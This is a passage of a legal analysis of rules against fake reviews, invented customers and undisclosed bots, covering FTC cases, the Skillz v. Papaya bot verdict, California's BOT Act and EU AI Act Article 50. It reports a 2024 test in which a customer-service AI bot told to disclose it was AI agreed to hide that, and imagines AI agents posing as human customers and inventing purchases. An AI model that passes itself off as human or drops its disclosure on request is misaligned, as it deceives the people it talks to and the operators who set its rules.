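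Fake signs of influence include followers, likes, shares and comments from bots or accounts with no real person behind them. An AI agent's account clearly fits that description. The rule covers companies that make their own fake followers as well as those that buy them, because it also applies to those who "procure" them, and the FTC gives that word its everyday meaning of obtaining something. The rule does not cover metrics that the public cannot see, even if they raise a post in a platform's ranking.

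Enforcement so far appears to have focused on older forms of deception. In December 2025 the FTC sent companies letters warning of possible breaches and gave them five business days to describe what they would do in response. The template, the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), uses the example of a company that pays employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

### The European and British bans

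Entry 22 of the EU's blacklist has banned posing as a consumer from the start. The European Parliament and Council later added two entries on reviews, which have applied since May 2022. Under entry 23b, a trader may not state that reviews come from consumers who bought or used a product unless it takes reasonable and proportionate steps to check. Entry 23c bans submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote products, and misrepresenting reviews or "social endorsements", such as likes.

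Entry 23b applies mainly to shops and review sites. It does not require them to catch every fake, but checks that were proportionate when employees wrote the fakes may be too weak against agents. A shop that accepts a review from anyone with an email address would struggle to call that a reasonable check today. Requiring a purchase is stronger, though a maker can buy its own headset, and the requirement does very little for a free game.

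Britain replaced its version of the EU rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. The Act bans traders from submitting or commissioning fake reviews or reviews that conceal an incentive, and from offering fake reviews as a service. A review is fake if it purports to be based on "a person's genuine experience" but isn't. Those who publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority also obtained undertakings on fake reviews from Google in January 2025 and Amazon in June 2025, through an investigation under the older law.

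### A customer with an invented life

If the headset maker runs the forum account, entry 22 is the closest precedent in this body of law. A trader breaches it by posing as a consumer, even if the headset is good and the newcomer never buys it.

It is harder to say when the breach began. The account's earlier posts about joysticks and screen mounts promote nothing that the maker sells, so on their own they may not be a commercial practice. The maker could argue that only the recommendation counts. A regulator would answer that the months of small talk were meant to make the recommendation believable, and that a practice can consist of a series of acts. The regulator has the stronger argument if the maker planned the series. Its case is weaker if the agent chatted for months on its own initiative and only later decided to sell something.

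American law poses a different problem, because the recommendation is not a "consumer review". The FTC limits that term to evaluations on a site, or part of a site, dedicated to receiving and displaying them. When a consumer group asked about Reddit, the FTC answered that ordinary comments there are not consumer reviews, though they might be "consumer testimonials" if, for example, an advertiser had paid for them. A testimonial is a promotional message that people are likely to take for a consumer's opinion or experience. The same post from an enthusiast with no connection to the maker would be neither a review nor a testimonial. But the maker's agent is promoting the maker's product, so its post is a testimonial, and the ban on testimonials from people who don't exist applies.

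The rules on insiders fit AI agents less well. They cover testimonials by a company's "officers, managers, employees, or agents", but a testimonial must come, or purport to come, from an individual, which the FTC defines as a single human being. An account that openly identifies itself as software and conceals only that the headset maker runs it may therefore fall outside both the insider rules and the ban on non-existent reviewers. The FTC could still use the Endorsement Guides. It might also use a separate section of the rule, which forbids a business from presenting an "entity" it controls as a source of independent opinions about products like its own.

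### An agent that has tried the product

Suppose the booking company runs the agent from the earlier example, which has called its flight-booking service ten thousand times. The agent posts on a review site, under the name of a retired pilot, that the service is reliable. The statement is accurate and based on real testing.

Under the American rule the review is still fake, because the pilot does not exist. The FTC's first draft would have prohibited any review by someone who does not exist, but the agency narrowed it, partly to avoid outlawing virtual influencers. The rule still prohibits misleading people about whether the reviewer exists, and using the pilot's name does that. The review is also fake under the British definition, because it purports to be based on a person's genuine experience but is based on automated calls.

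Suppose the account is called "Automated tester" and reports only the failure rate, so that neither falsehood remains. If it hides that the booking company runs it, the company still faces the same objection as Reverb did, however accurate the figures are. An agent that has tested a product therefore needs to disclose both that it is automated and who runs it. A reader who knows both learns something useful from the report.

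### The hobbyist's agent

These rules don't cover a hobbyist who runs a forum agent for fun. The American ban on fake reviews and testimonials applies to a "business", which includes individuals only if they sell products or services. The European and British bans apply to traders. The rule on fake followers applies to anyone, but only where the followers misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose.

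His agent could claim to have worn the headset on a twelve-hour flight to Sydney without breaking these rules, though the claim would be as false as the maker's. The exemption is sensible for people, since nobody wants the FTC to investigate a man for exaggerating about his headphones. But it rests on the assumption that someone with nothing to sell won't go to the trouble of inventing many customers, and a hobbyist with an agent can do that with hardly any effort.

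### When personas cost almost nothing

Labour used to limit how many fake customers a seller could run. At three accounts per employee, Sunday Riley would have needed 134 people to run 400 of them. Professionals could run more accounts each. Suppose each persona writes ten forum posts a week and each post takes six minutes, including reading the thread. Running 400 personas would then take 400 hours a week, or ten full-time staff, and cost $8,000 at $20 an hour. If an AI agent can read the thread and write the post for two cents, the same 4,000 posts cost $80. Sellers still have to pay for accounts and phone numbers, and moderators will close some of the accounts, but the labour cost nearly disappears even if these figures are somewhat off.

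The FTC anticipated part of this problem. In a footnote to the 2024 rule, it warned that AI tools can quickly and cheaply generate large numbers of realistic fake reviews, and it confirmed that the rule covers them. But a persona does more than post a review. It has a history, replies to questions and remembers that another member's dog was ill. Reverb's staff wrote "Really Cool Game" and left it at that, presumably because they had other work to do. A long and friendly posting history was decent evidence that a member was genuine when it took a person's time to build, but a seller can now manufacture that history along with the recommendation.

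The number of people who seem to agree also affects what readers believe. When twelve strangers praise a headset and one of them complains about the price, their praise looks like the forum's settled view rather than one person's opinion. Lord Tenterden's remark about two bidders applies here too. Yet the rules on reviews mostly concern individual texts, such as whether a reviewer exists or used the product. The closest rule on crowds is the ban on fake signs of influence, which applies more readily to inflated follower and like counts than to staged conversations.

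Employees were another obstacle, because they need instructions and can refuse or tell others. Riley had to explain her scheme in an email, which the FTC later quoted against her. An agent also needs instructions, and a prompt such as "create 400 customers" would be just as damaging if somebody kept it, but "raise sales" would prove much less. Penalties apply per violation, and the FTC has left the courts to decide how to count violations, so 4,000 posts from a single prompt might be 4,000 violations or far fewer.

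## Software that poses as a person in paid chats and games

Customers of a dating site or cash tournament pay to talk to or play against other people, so a fake person deprives them of part of what they bought. A fake customer who praises a headset in a forum, by contrast, is there to sell a separate product. A regulator's job is easier in the paid chat or game because it doesn't have to prove that the fake said anything untrue about a product, and it should need little evidence that paying customers care whether the other party is a person.

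### Dating profiles with nobody behind them

JDI Dating, an English company, ran 18 dating sites that people could join for free. According to the FTC's 2014 complaint, new members got messages as soon as they set up a profile. The messages appeared to come from people nearby who liked them and wanted to meet. To reply, members had to buy a membership for $10 to $30 a month. Nearly all of the messages came from computer-generated profiles, which JDI called "Virtual Cupids" and which had photos and details that imitated those of real people.

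JDI had marked the fake profiles with a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page. The FTC thought members were unlikely to notice the symbol, much less understand it. Labeling AI agents with a discreet robot icon would likely draw the same objection. JDI and its owner, William Mark Thomas, settled by agreeing to pay $616,165 and accepting an order against further misrepresentation. Part of the complaint concerned subscriptions that renewed without proper consent, so the fake profiles don't account for the whole sum.

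In 2016 the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia settled with Ruby Corp., the owner of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people looking for affairs. Until August 2014, the site used fake profiles of women to persuade men with free accounts to become paying members. Ruby paid about $1.66 million, split between the FTC and the states. The case also covered the 2015 data breach that exposed the site's users, so this amount, too, is a poor guide to what a company would pay for using fake profiles alone.

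In the EU, entry 22 of the blacklist would probably cover both schemes, because a site that poses as one of its own members is posing as a consumer.

### Anonymous messages from the company

In 2021, NGL Labs launched an app for receiving anonymous messages from friends and followers. A user posts a link on social media with a prompt, such as "If you could change anything about me, what would it be?", and anyone who follows the link can answer anonymously. The app attracted little interest at first. According to a complaint announced by the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney in July 2024, NGL began answering the prompts itself in 2022 with automatic messages that seemed to come from real people, including "are you straight?" and "I know what you did".

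NGL accompanied each reply with an offer to reveal the sender for up to $9.99 a week. Subscribers got only hints, such as the sender's type of phone and general location. The automatic messages had no sender to reveal. When customers complained, NGL's product lead wrote "Lol suckers" to the founders. The FTC later quoted the remark as a warning to other businesses.

NGL and two founders settled for $5 million, of which $4.5 million was for refunds. The order banned them from offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18, and from misrepresenting who sends the messages on any app. The ban on misrepresentation would also apply if an AI agent wrote the messages. The FTC stopped accepting refund claims on 6 April 2026 and expected to pay refunds that year.

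In September 2025 the government sued Iconic Hearts, the operator of a rival app called Sendit, over much the same scheme. The FTC alleges that the company and its chief executive, Hunter Rice, sent users fake and often sexual messages, then sold them a "Diamond Membership" to find out who had written. Many of the users were children, and in 2022 alone more than 116,000 gave their age as under 13. The agency therefore calls the fake messages unfair to young users as well as deceptive.

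Iconic Hearts moved to dismiss the FTC's lawsuit, arguing that the agency had copied its allegations from the NGL complaint without facts to show that Sendit fabricated messages to children under 13 (MLex, *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit*, 2026). The company filed its final brief on the motion in March (MLex, *Sendit messaging app files reply in support of dismissing US FTC's COPPA*, 2026), and the suit remained pending.

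Nobody who receives an anonymous "would you ever get with me?" can tell whether a classmate or software sent it, so proof has to come from inside the company. In the NGL case, the FTC had the executives' own messages. Disappointed subscribers also helped, because they soon noticed that the feature meant to reveal senders didn't do so. An AI agent could flirt for months, remember birthdays and apologize for a slow reply. A paying customer who believed he was talking to a person would be just as deceived, but he would have no reason to complain.

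### What Papaya told its players

So far, courts have examined fake participants most fully in cases about games. Skillz and Papaya Gaming both offer mobile games in which people pay an entry fee and compete for cash. Skillz started in 2012 and mostly pairs two players. Papaya followed in 2019 with tournaments that could include 20 or more players. Both had to persuade app stores and payment companies that they sold contests of skill rather than gambling.

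In *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd* (2025), Judge Denise Cote listed Papaya's public claims. Papaya said its games were "fair" and "skill-based", and that it would match customers with "other players within the same skill level". It also said the winners would be the "individuals" who made better use of their skill, and that it had "no vested interest" in who won. Its video advertisements showed humans playing.

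From 2019 until at least November 2023, many of the players in Papaya's tournaments were bots. Tushnet (2026), in *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*, reports from the court's later opinion that they "were not artificially intelligent players". Contestants were ranked by score, so a bot didn't have to play any cards. It needed only a username, a profile and a score, which Papaya's algorithms assigned.

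"Liquidity bots" filled empty places in tournaments. A new platform has too few customers to start a tournament at four in the morning, and a customer who has to wait for a result can't pay to enter the next one. A tournament advertised for 20 players could consist of one person and 19 bots, according to *Skillz v. Papaya*, the law firm DWO's account of the judgment.

Papaya used "tailored bots" to fix results by deciding where a customer should finish and setting every other score to match. It could give someone on a losing streak a win to keep them paying. These bots appeared in more than 630 million of the 2.6 billion tournaments that Papaya held from 2021 to 2024. Over half of its human customers played at least once against bots set to beat them. In all, about 13 million bots and 11 million people took part. Papaya paid customers about $2 billion of the $6.7 billion it advertised as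 prizes awarded.

A hypothetical tournament shows why "no vested interest" was hard to defend. Five people pay $6 each and the winner gets $25, so the operator keeps $5 whoever wins. If four of the players are instead bots, which pay nothing, the operator keeps the remaining customer's $6 if she loses but is down $19 if she wins, which gives it a strong financial interest in the result. Papaya answered that it made less money in sessions with bots precisely because bots pay no entry fees, and Cote left that dispute to the jury.

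The same arithmetic supports the allegation that hidden bots turn a contest of skill into gambling against the house. Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming* predicts that consumers' lawyers will use that theory and says the jury accepted it. The description of the verdict is slightly overstated, because the claims before the jury were for false advertising and deceptive practices, not illegal gambling.

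### Why silence was no defence

Skillz sued Papaya in March 2024 under the federal Lanham Act, which lets businesses sue competitors over false advertising, and New York's law against deceptive practices. Papaya first argued that it had never claimed to have no bots. The court accepted in 2024 that Skillz had not yet identified an expressly false statement, but held that words like "individuals" and "players" could imply human opponents, according to Kelley Drye's *Game Company Hit with $420+ Million False Advertising Verdict*.

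In October 2025 Cote went further and wrote that a jury could find Papaya's advertisements literally false, because an advertisement can be literally false if its words and images in context "necessarily and unambiguously imply a false message". If an advertisement is literally false, the court presumes that it deceived people, and the competitor needs no survey. If it is merely misleading, the competitor must show that consumers were confused, or that the deception was deliberate and bad enough for the court to presume confusion.

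Skillz had considerable evidence that Papaya's deception was deliberate. Papaya had told suspicious customers more than 200 times that it did not use bots. It removed posts about bots from its Facebook group, and its chief technology officer had one suspicious player's account closed because the player "smells like trouble". When too many people noticed the bots, executives adjusted them to look more human. A Papaya witness called the denials a mistake by the customer support contractor. The executives declined to answer questions, citing their right against self-incrimination.

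Papaya also argued that the Lanham Act creates no general duty to disclose bots. DWO explains that the court thought this was irrelevant, because Skillz was suing over what Papaya had said. So the case does not establish that an operator who says nothing about its players violates the Act.

Its last argument on this point was that bots are so common in the industry that consumers "fully expect" them. Cote replied that this argument did not address the evidence. The argument is also hard to reconcile with 200 denials, since a company would have no reason to deny something consumers already knew.

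### What the 66.8% measured

Skillz hired the economist Andreas Groehn to test what players believed and whether they cared. In April 2025 he surveyed 400 people who had played one of four games from the two companies. After watching a Papaya advertisement, 45.8% thought the game had only human players. After reading a description assembled from Papaya's own statements, 60% did. Either share would easily qualify as a "significant minority", the FTC's term.

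In a second survey, of 500 people, Groehn asked half of them whether they would stop playing if they learned that some opponents were bots. The figure that commentators quote is the 66.8% who said they were likely or very likely to stop. He asked the other half whether they would continue, and only 51.2% said they were unlikely or very unlikely to. For comparison, he asked the same people about having to wait an hour for their results.

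| Change to the game | Likely to stop | Unlikely to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Some opponents are bots | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One-hour wait for the result | 54.8% | 40.8% |

Bots put off 10 to 12 percentage points more respondents than a tedious wait did, while the wording of the question moved the answers by 14 to 16 points. These results support a weaker claim than "two thirds would leave". Papaya objected that the survey measured anger at having been deceived. This criticism is fair, because a person may resent a hidden bot but accept one that is announced. Judge Cote admitted the survey and left the objection for cross-examination.

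The conduct of Papaya and its customers is probably better evidence of materiality. Customers asked about bots, complained about them and asked to close their accounts. On damages, Papaya wanted the experts to imagine a version of the company that kept its bots but dropped the false statements. The court answered that no such company could have existed, because payment processors would have refused it and players would not have wanted the product.

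### The verdict, the judgment and the appeal

On 23 April 2026 the jury awarded Skillz $420 million in damages. It also advised the court that Papaya had unjustly gained $719 million in profits, or $652 million if measured by what it saved on attracting customers.

The $719 million comes from a fairly simple model. Skillz's expert, Jim Bergman, found that Skillz had spent 2.10 times as much as Papaya to acquire each paying user at a similar stage of growth. He divided Papaya's yearly growth by that ratio to estimate how it would have grown without bots, then calculated the difference in profit. Papaya objected that this attributed the entire gap to the bots, when its interface, social media and loyalty programmes might have helped. Cote found that Papaya had not identified any overlooked factor that would materially change the result, though a cautious reader may still think the estimate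 depends heavily on the ratio.

In July 2026 Cote ordered Papaya to hand over the $719 million in place of the damages, plus about $10.1 million in legal fees. She refused to double the sum. Two days later she also refused to ban Papaya from using bots, because Skillz had proved false advertising and, in Tushnet's summary, "not bot use as such". She rejected Skillz's request for a notice about the old bots on Papaya's games for six months, partly because the advertising had ended over two years earlier, "probably an infinity in the online gaming world".

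Papaya said it would take the case to the federal appeals court, according to CTech's *Papaya ordered to pay $719 million in Skillz dispute*, and expects the process to last several years. Papaya, which is based in Israel, has meanwhile sought protection from Skillz there. It offered to set aside about $100 million in a supervised fund during 2026, according to CTech's *Papaya creates $100 million safety net while appealing $719 million Skillz ruling*.

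In October an American bankruptcy judge restricted payments from Papaya's US accounts after finding that the company had moved more than $70 million to Israel in the months before the trial without telling the New York court. By then the debt had grown to roughly $730 million, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026). Papaya's creditors were due to vote on a revised repayment plan on 8 November.

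### Free games that fill their matches

Free games often need fake opponents for the same reasons as Papaya did. A match designed for a hundred players is no fun with far fewer, and beginners who lose every time tend to quit. In 2019 Epic Games announced that it would add bots to ordinary matches of *Fortnite*, with fewer as a player improved and none in competitive modes. Some mobile games show a lobby filling up with names and national flags without disclosing that they use bots, and the "opponents" keep playing even when the phone is offline.

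Section 5 also applies to games with no entry fee. A free game earns money from advertising and in-game sales, so it is commerce, and a lobby full of invented names is a representation even if the app store page never promises human opponents. Materiality is harder to establish, because the player has staked nothing and, if he enjoyed the match, it isn't obvious what he would have done differently had he known.

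A player who knew that most of his opponents were bots might not have bought a gold cape for his character. Decorative items are a large part of what free games sell, and people buy them at least partly so that others will see them. A player who pays $15 to impress 99 opponents gets less than he expected if 80 of them are software. The FTC could support that argument with the game's sales data, for instance by showing that people buy capes after matches in which bots wore them. A regulator would have an easier time in the EU, because the European Commission's guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive counts even a decision to keep using a service as a transactional decision.

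Expectations cut the other way. Even among people who had played cash games, more than half did not come away from Papaya's video believing that every opponent was human, and players of free games have probably met more bots. The audience matters, though: an eight-year-old who is proud of beating "Lukas" from Germany is the consumer whose beliefs count if the game targets children. (Article 50(1) asks a related question about game characters, whether their artificial nature is obvious, and for a shopkeeper in an enchanted village it is.)

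### What people do differently once they know

Two experiments from 2019 tested whether people behave as if it matters that they are dealing with software rather than a person. A company might argue that it shouldn't matter as long as the conversation is pleasant or the match is close. Both experiments predate chatbots that can talk fluently on almost any topic, so the technology they used is dated.

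Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from either human workers or a voice bot. When the bot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%, and customers became curt and judged the same bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

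Disclosing the bot later in the call reduced sales less. Sellers will be tempted to delay disclosure, but the American rule on deceptive first contact still applies. An 80% drop in sales is very strong evidence that disclosure is material to customers, even if they were wrong about the bot's competence. However, this evidence comes from one company's highly structured calls.

Disclosing that a player is a bot can also reduce cooperation. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating the other but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The researchers paired each participant with a person or a bot, and either told the truth or lied about which it was. Bots were better than humans at getting people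 to cooperate, but only when people thought the bots were human. People who believed, rightly or wrongly, that they were playing a bot remained less willing to cooperate, even after many cooperative rounds.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. In two-player games with 3,552 people, players became less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other side. But when they knew only that it might be, they behaved much as they did towards a human.

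That second result is a problem for anyone who drafts notices, because a line in the lobby that reads "some players may be bots" could leave behaviour unchanged. People who read it may not mind the odds, or they may go on assuming that the opponent in front of them is a person, in which case only a label on that particular opponent would help. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

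### Operators who run agents, and players who bring them

The precedents apply easily to an operator who runs the agents and makes money from them. Suppose the flight simulator forum charges $5 a month for a members' lounge, and its owner keeps the lounge active with thirty AI agents under human names. This is the same scheme as JDI's, except that the agents converse better. It makes no difference that the agents choose their own words, because the profiles deceived JDI's members before those members had read much.

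An operator could try to improve on Papaya by using AI agents that actually play the cards at the customer's own level, and letting the best score win. The "skill-based" claim might then be true, but the claim to match customers with other players would still be false as most readers would understand it. The operator would also still have a stake in the result. In the $6 tournament, a customer who wins one time in five against four equal agents leaves the operator $1 on average, the same as it earns per person when all five players are human. If the operator makes the agents slightly better, so that she wins one time in ten, it earns $3.50 on average. No customer could detect the change from her own results in one evening.

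The legal position is different when a player, rather than the operator, supplies the agent. Suppose Dana lets an AI agent play her tournaments while she is at work. She isn't obviously a trader, so the European rules don't cover her, and the FTC is unlikely to pursue an individual player. Her opponents have still lost the same thing as Papaya's customers did. The operator is the easier target. If it advertises "real players", agents like Dana's make that claim false, and because Section 5 doesn't require intent, the operator may not be able to plead ignorance for long. Papaya once blamed suspicious opponents on "rare cases where players use automated systems". Another company may soon be able to give that explanation truthfully, and the cases may no longer be rare.

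The British Gambling Commission's technical standards require online gambling operators to tell customers clearly if the operator's own robots play against them. Where customers might play against each other's robots, the operator should tell them this is possible and, if it forbids robots, explain how to report one. The standards cover only licensed gambling, but the same approach would suit any game played for money.

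A version of Dana's case also occurs on dating apps, without the site operator planning it. A man lets an agent write his messages, and a woman pays for a subscription to keep talking to him. Dvorak and colleagues found that people often let a language model make their decisions, and did so more readily when the other player wouldn't find out, so such cases will probably become more common. JDI's order concerned profiles that the company invented, whereas this man and his profile are real. The woman's complaint is against another customer, and consumer law offers her little help.

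The precedents are also weak where nobody promised human opponents. An app makes no false claim if it calls them only "opponents", gives them names like "Opponent 7" and tells users the truth when they ask. Skillz would have had no Lanham Act case against such an app. The FTC could still argue that a cash tournament by its nature implies human rivals, much as buyers make assumptions about a nearly new car sold at nearly full price. It would probably need a survey to support that argument, and a stronger one than Groehn's.

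Little legal protection remains when no money changes hands. Suppose a role-playing chat has dwindled to four members, and the hobbyist who hosts it adds a dozen agents under invented names to keep it going. One member spends most of a winter confiding in "Marta", one of the agents. He has lost more than the man who paid JDI $10 to answer a Virtual Cupid, but neither Section 5 nor the European directive gives him a claim, because the host sold him nothing.

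## Laws that make a machine say it is a machine

Some newer laws address the mistake made by the man in the role-playing chat, who took the software "Marta" for a person. California passed the first such American law in 2018, but limited it to bots that try to influence a sale or a vote. The EU's AI Act is not limited to those purposes.

### The parts of the BOT Act

California's BOT Act has applied since July 2019. It bans using a bot to communicate or interact online with someone in California "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" (Perkins Coie, *I Am Robot*, 2019). The ban applies only if the bot's user also intends to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

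Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as "an automated online account" whose posts and actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An AI agent that runs a forum account unaided easily fits this definition. Accounts that people and software share are harder to classify. If an employee writes 8 of an account's 40 posts a week and an agent writes the rest, the agent's share is 80%, but the Act gives no figure for "substantially all". A company could also have an employee approve each post and argue that every post is the result of a person. At two seconds per approval, one employee could approve the 4,000 weekly posts of 400 invented customers in a little over two hours.

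The Act's ban applies "online", which covers any public-facing website or app, including a flight simulator forum with 900 members. The Act defines an "online platform" as one with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States, but that definition belongs to a separate provision, under which service providers of online platforms owe no duty. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an early draft from March 2018 required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly and send regular reports to the state's attorney general.

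The two mental elements are the hardest to prove. In the first variant of the headset story, the maker told its agent to recommend the product and wanted readers to take the account for an ordinary member, which is an intent to mislead about artificial identity. But if the headset is good and every statement about it is true, the maker can argue that it deceived nobody about the content. A critic can reply that the content of a recommendation includes the suggestion that it comes from an independent hobbyist. The law's wording supports either reading.

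In the third variant, the agent invented a purchase in March, which is a plain falsehood about content. But nobody at the company intended it or knew of it, so the BOT Act probably doesn't cover this variant, even though it contains the biggest lie. The same variant may be the easiest to prove under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

The bot's user can meet the ban's purpose requirement without profiting from the sale. The hobbyist's agent encourages a purchase when it recommends a headset, but the hobbyist is protected because he does not intend to deceive anyone about it. The Act does not apply to Marta because she sells nothing and solicits no votes.

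### How AB 410 would have changed it

In February 2025, California Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025) to remove most of these conditions. Its last version dropped the requirements of intent to mislead, deception about content, and a sale or vote. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead anyone about what it was.

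The bill also redefined a bot as an account or application that a reasonable person could believe is human, and whose posts are mostly either not the result of a human being or the output of generative AI. The generative AI test would have covered the employee who clicks "approve" all afternoon, because the posts would still be AI output. The bill would have required a notice for all three headset variants and for Marta.

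Wilson's first draft placed these duties on the bot itself. The Assembly's privacy committee sensibly moved them to the person who uses the bot, because nobody can collect a $1,000 penalty from an account. The committee's analysis, *AB 410* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), also shows why a duty to "ensure" honest answers is stricter than a duty to instruct the bot to be honest. It describes how WIRED tested a customer service bot from Bland AI in 2024, using a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but soon agreed to hide it, promising that the patient "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". Newer models may be harder to persuade, but an operator under AB 410 would have carried the risk of the bot disobeying its instructions.

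The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that a Senate committee voted 7–0 on 18 August to place it on the suspense file, where the legislature sets aside bills that would cost the state money, and held it there on 29 August. A committee can stop a bill this way without a recorded reason or a vote of the full chamber. The BOT Act still has its 2018 wording.

### Utah, Maine and the companion laws

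Other states have passed narrower disclosure laws, and they differ most in what triggers the notice.

| Law | Trigger | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as amended in 2025 | A business uses generative AI in a consumer transaction and the customer clearly asks about it | That the customer is dealing with AI and not a human |
| The same Act, for licensed occupations | A high-risk interaction, such as one involving health advice | A prominent notice, even if nobody asks |
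| Maine's 2025 law on AI in consumer transactions | Software used in trade with a consumer might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human | A clear and conspicuous notice |
| New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025 | A person uses an AI companion | A notice at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | A companion chatbot would lead a reasonable person to think it is human | A clear and conspicuous notice, plus regular reminders for users known to be minors |

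Maine's law fits the headset maker's agent best, because it doesn't depend on what the maker intended. The maker could still argue that a forum post isn't trade with a consumer. Utah's duty to answer does little for the newcomer, who has no reason to ask whether a friendly member with months of posts is a person.

The companion laws might apply to Marta. Legislators wrote them in response to products that offer friendship or romance, and the definitions centre on software that sustains a human-like relationship with someone over time. New York's law can apply even if nobody pays for the service. A host who put such an agent into a role-playing chat could therefore owe the member a notice, although legislators had openly marketed apps in mind and a court might hesitate to extend the law to a hobbyist. California's law excludes video game characters that talk only about the game and do not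 discuss subjects such as self-harm and sex.

### Federal moves against state AI laws

No federal statute overrides any of these laws. The main attempts to override them so far have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The December 2025 order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

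In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that would treat state AI laws as pre-empted, meaning displaced by federal law, to the extent that they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes the FTC's theory that companies risk deceiving consumers when they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to pre-empt state law. Even if the agency does have that power, its theory is a poor fit for bot disclosure, because disclosing that an agent is software makes its output more accurate. The FTC itself took JDI Dating to court over computer-generated profiles that passed for people.

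The proposals in Congress focus on companies that develop AI. A House draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a later bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but it would not affect state rules for those who deploy or use AI. The BOT Act applies to whoever uses the bot, so it would probably remain in force under either bill. In November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, called for a federal minimum standard that would leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, which makes a broad override of state laws less likely.

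### A bill about scrapers that mentions AI agents

In July 2026 Representative Laurel Lee of Florida introduced a federal bill, H.R. 9915, with one Democratic and one Republican co-sponsor. It targets crawlers and scrapers that hide what they are, or impersonate human users, to collect website data without permission, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots*. Most of the supporters Lee's office lists are publishers, with Reddit as the exception.

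The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) may also cover agents that post, because the bill loosely defines a bot as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website. It names AI agents as an example. An agent has to access a forum before it can post there, so it meets this definition. The bill would treat it as a "stealth bot" if it interacts with the site without first disclosing its identity and purpose, for instance in the user-agent string, a short label that software sends when it requests a page.

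But the bot has to make that disclosure only in a form that the website's operator can read, and the members may never see it. A headset maker's agent would not be a stealth bot if it sent an honest label to the forum's server, even if the company let every member believe that the account belonged to a retired pilot.

Even for real stealth bots, the first of the bill's two bans applies only if the access is likely to damage, impair or burden the site's technical or commercial operation. A bot that posts ten times a week won't strain a server, but a forum that loses paying members because they no longer trust one another has a better argument, since losing them burdens its commercial operation.

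The second ban seems more likely to cover forum agents. It forbids intentionally concealing a bot's nature so that it appears to be a human user "for use in connection with a generative AI model or service". Given the bill's purpose, those last words most likely refer to scraping text to feed a model, but read literally they also cover a forum agent that runs on one. The ban doesn't require a sale, so even the hobbyist might be liable if he meant his agent to pass for a person. The bill gives the FTC no power to settle this by regulation, so the courts would have to. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

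### What Article 50(1) covers

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to build those systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This includes a company that builds a forum agent for its own use. The duty applies to free and open-source systems, but not to systems that exist only for scientific research.

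The fullest explanation of the duty is the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). They are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duty began to apply, and formally adopted them in November. It said it needed the time in between to translate them into every EU language (European Commission, 2026).

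The text approved in July, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), breaks the scope of the duty into four elements:

1. The software is an AI system. An out-of-office email or a set of rule-based quick replies is not.
2. Its provider intends it to interact. Information or actions must be able to pass both ways, with a "genuine conversational or responsive character". A single exchange is enough, and the software may be the one to start it.
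3. The interaction is direct. If a customer service employee uses AI to help draft an answer and then sends it, the customer is interacting with the employee.
4. The other party is a natural person. Calls between two AI systems don't count if nobody is meant to see the result.

The Commission's examples include "AI bots on social networks and media", so the forum agent is covered. The third element is better than the BOT Act at dealing with the employee who approves posts by the thousand. The possibility of human review alone does not remove the duty to disclose. AI output counts as human only if people have "properly reviewed and sent" it as the main participants in the conversation, and an employee who spends two seconds on each post has not properly reviewed it.

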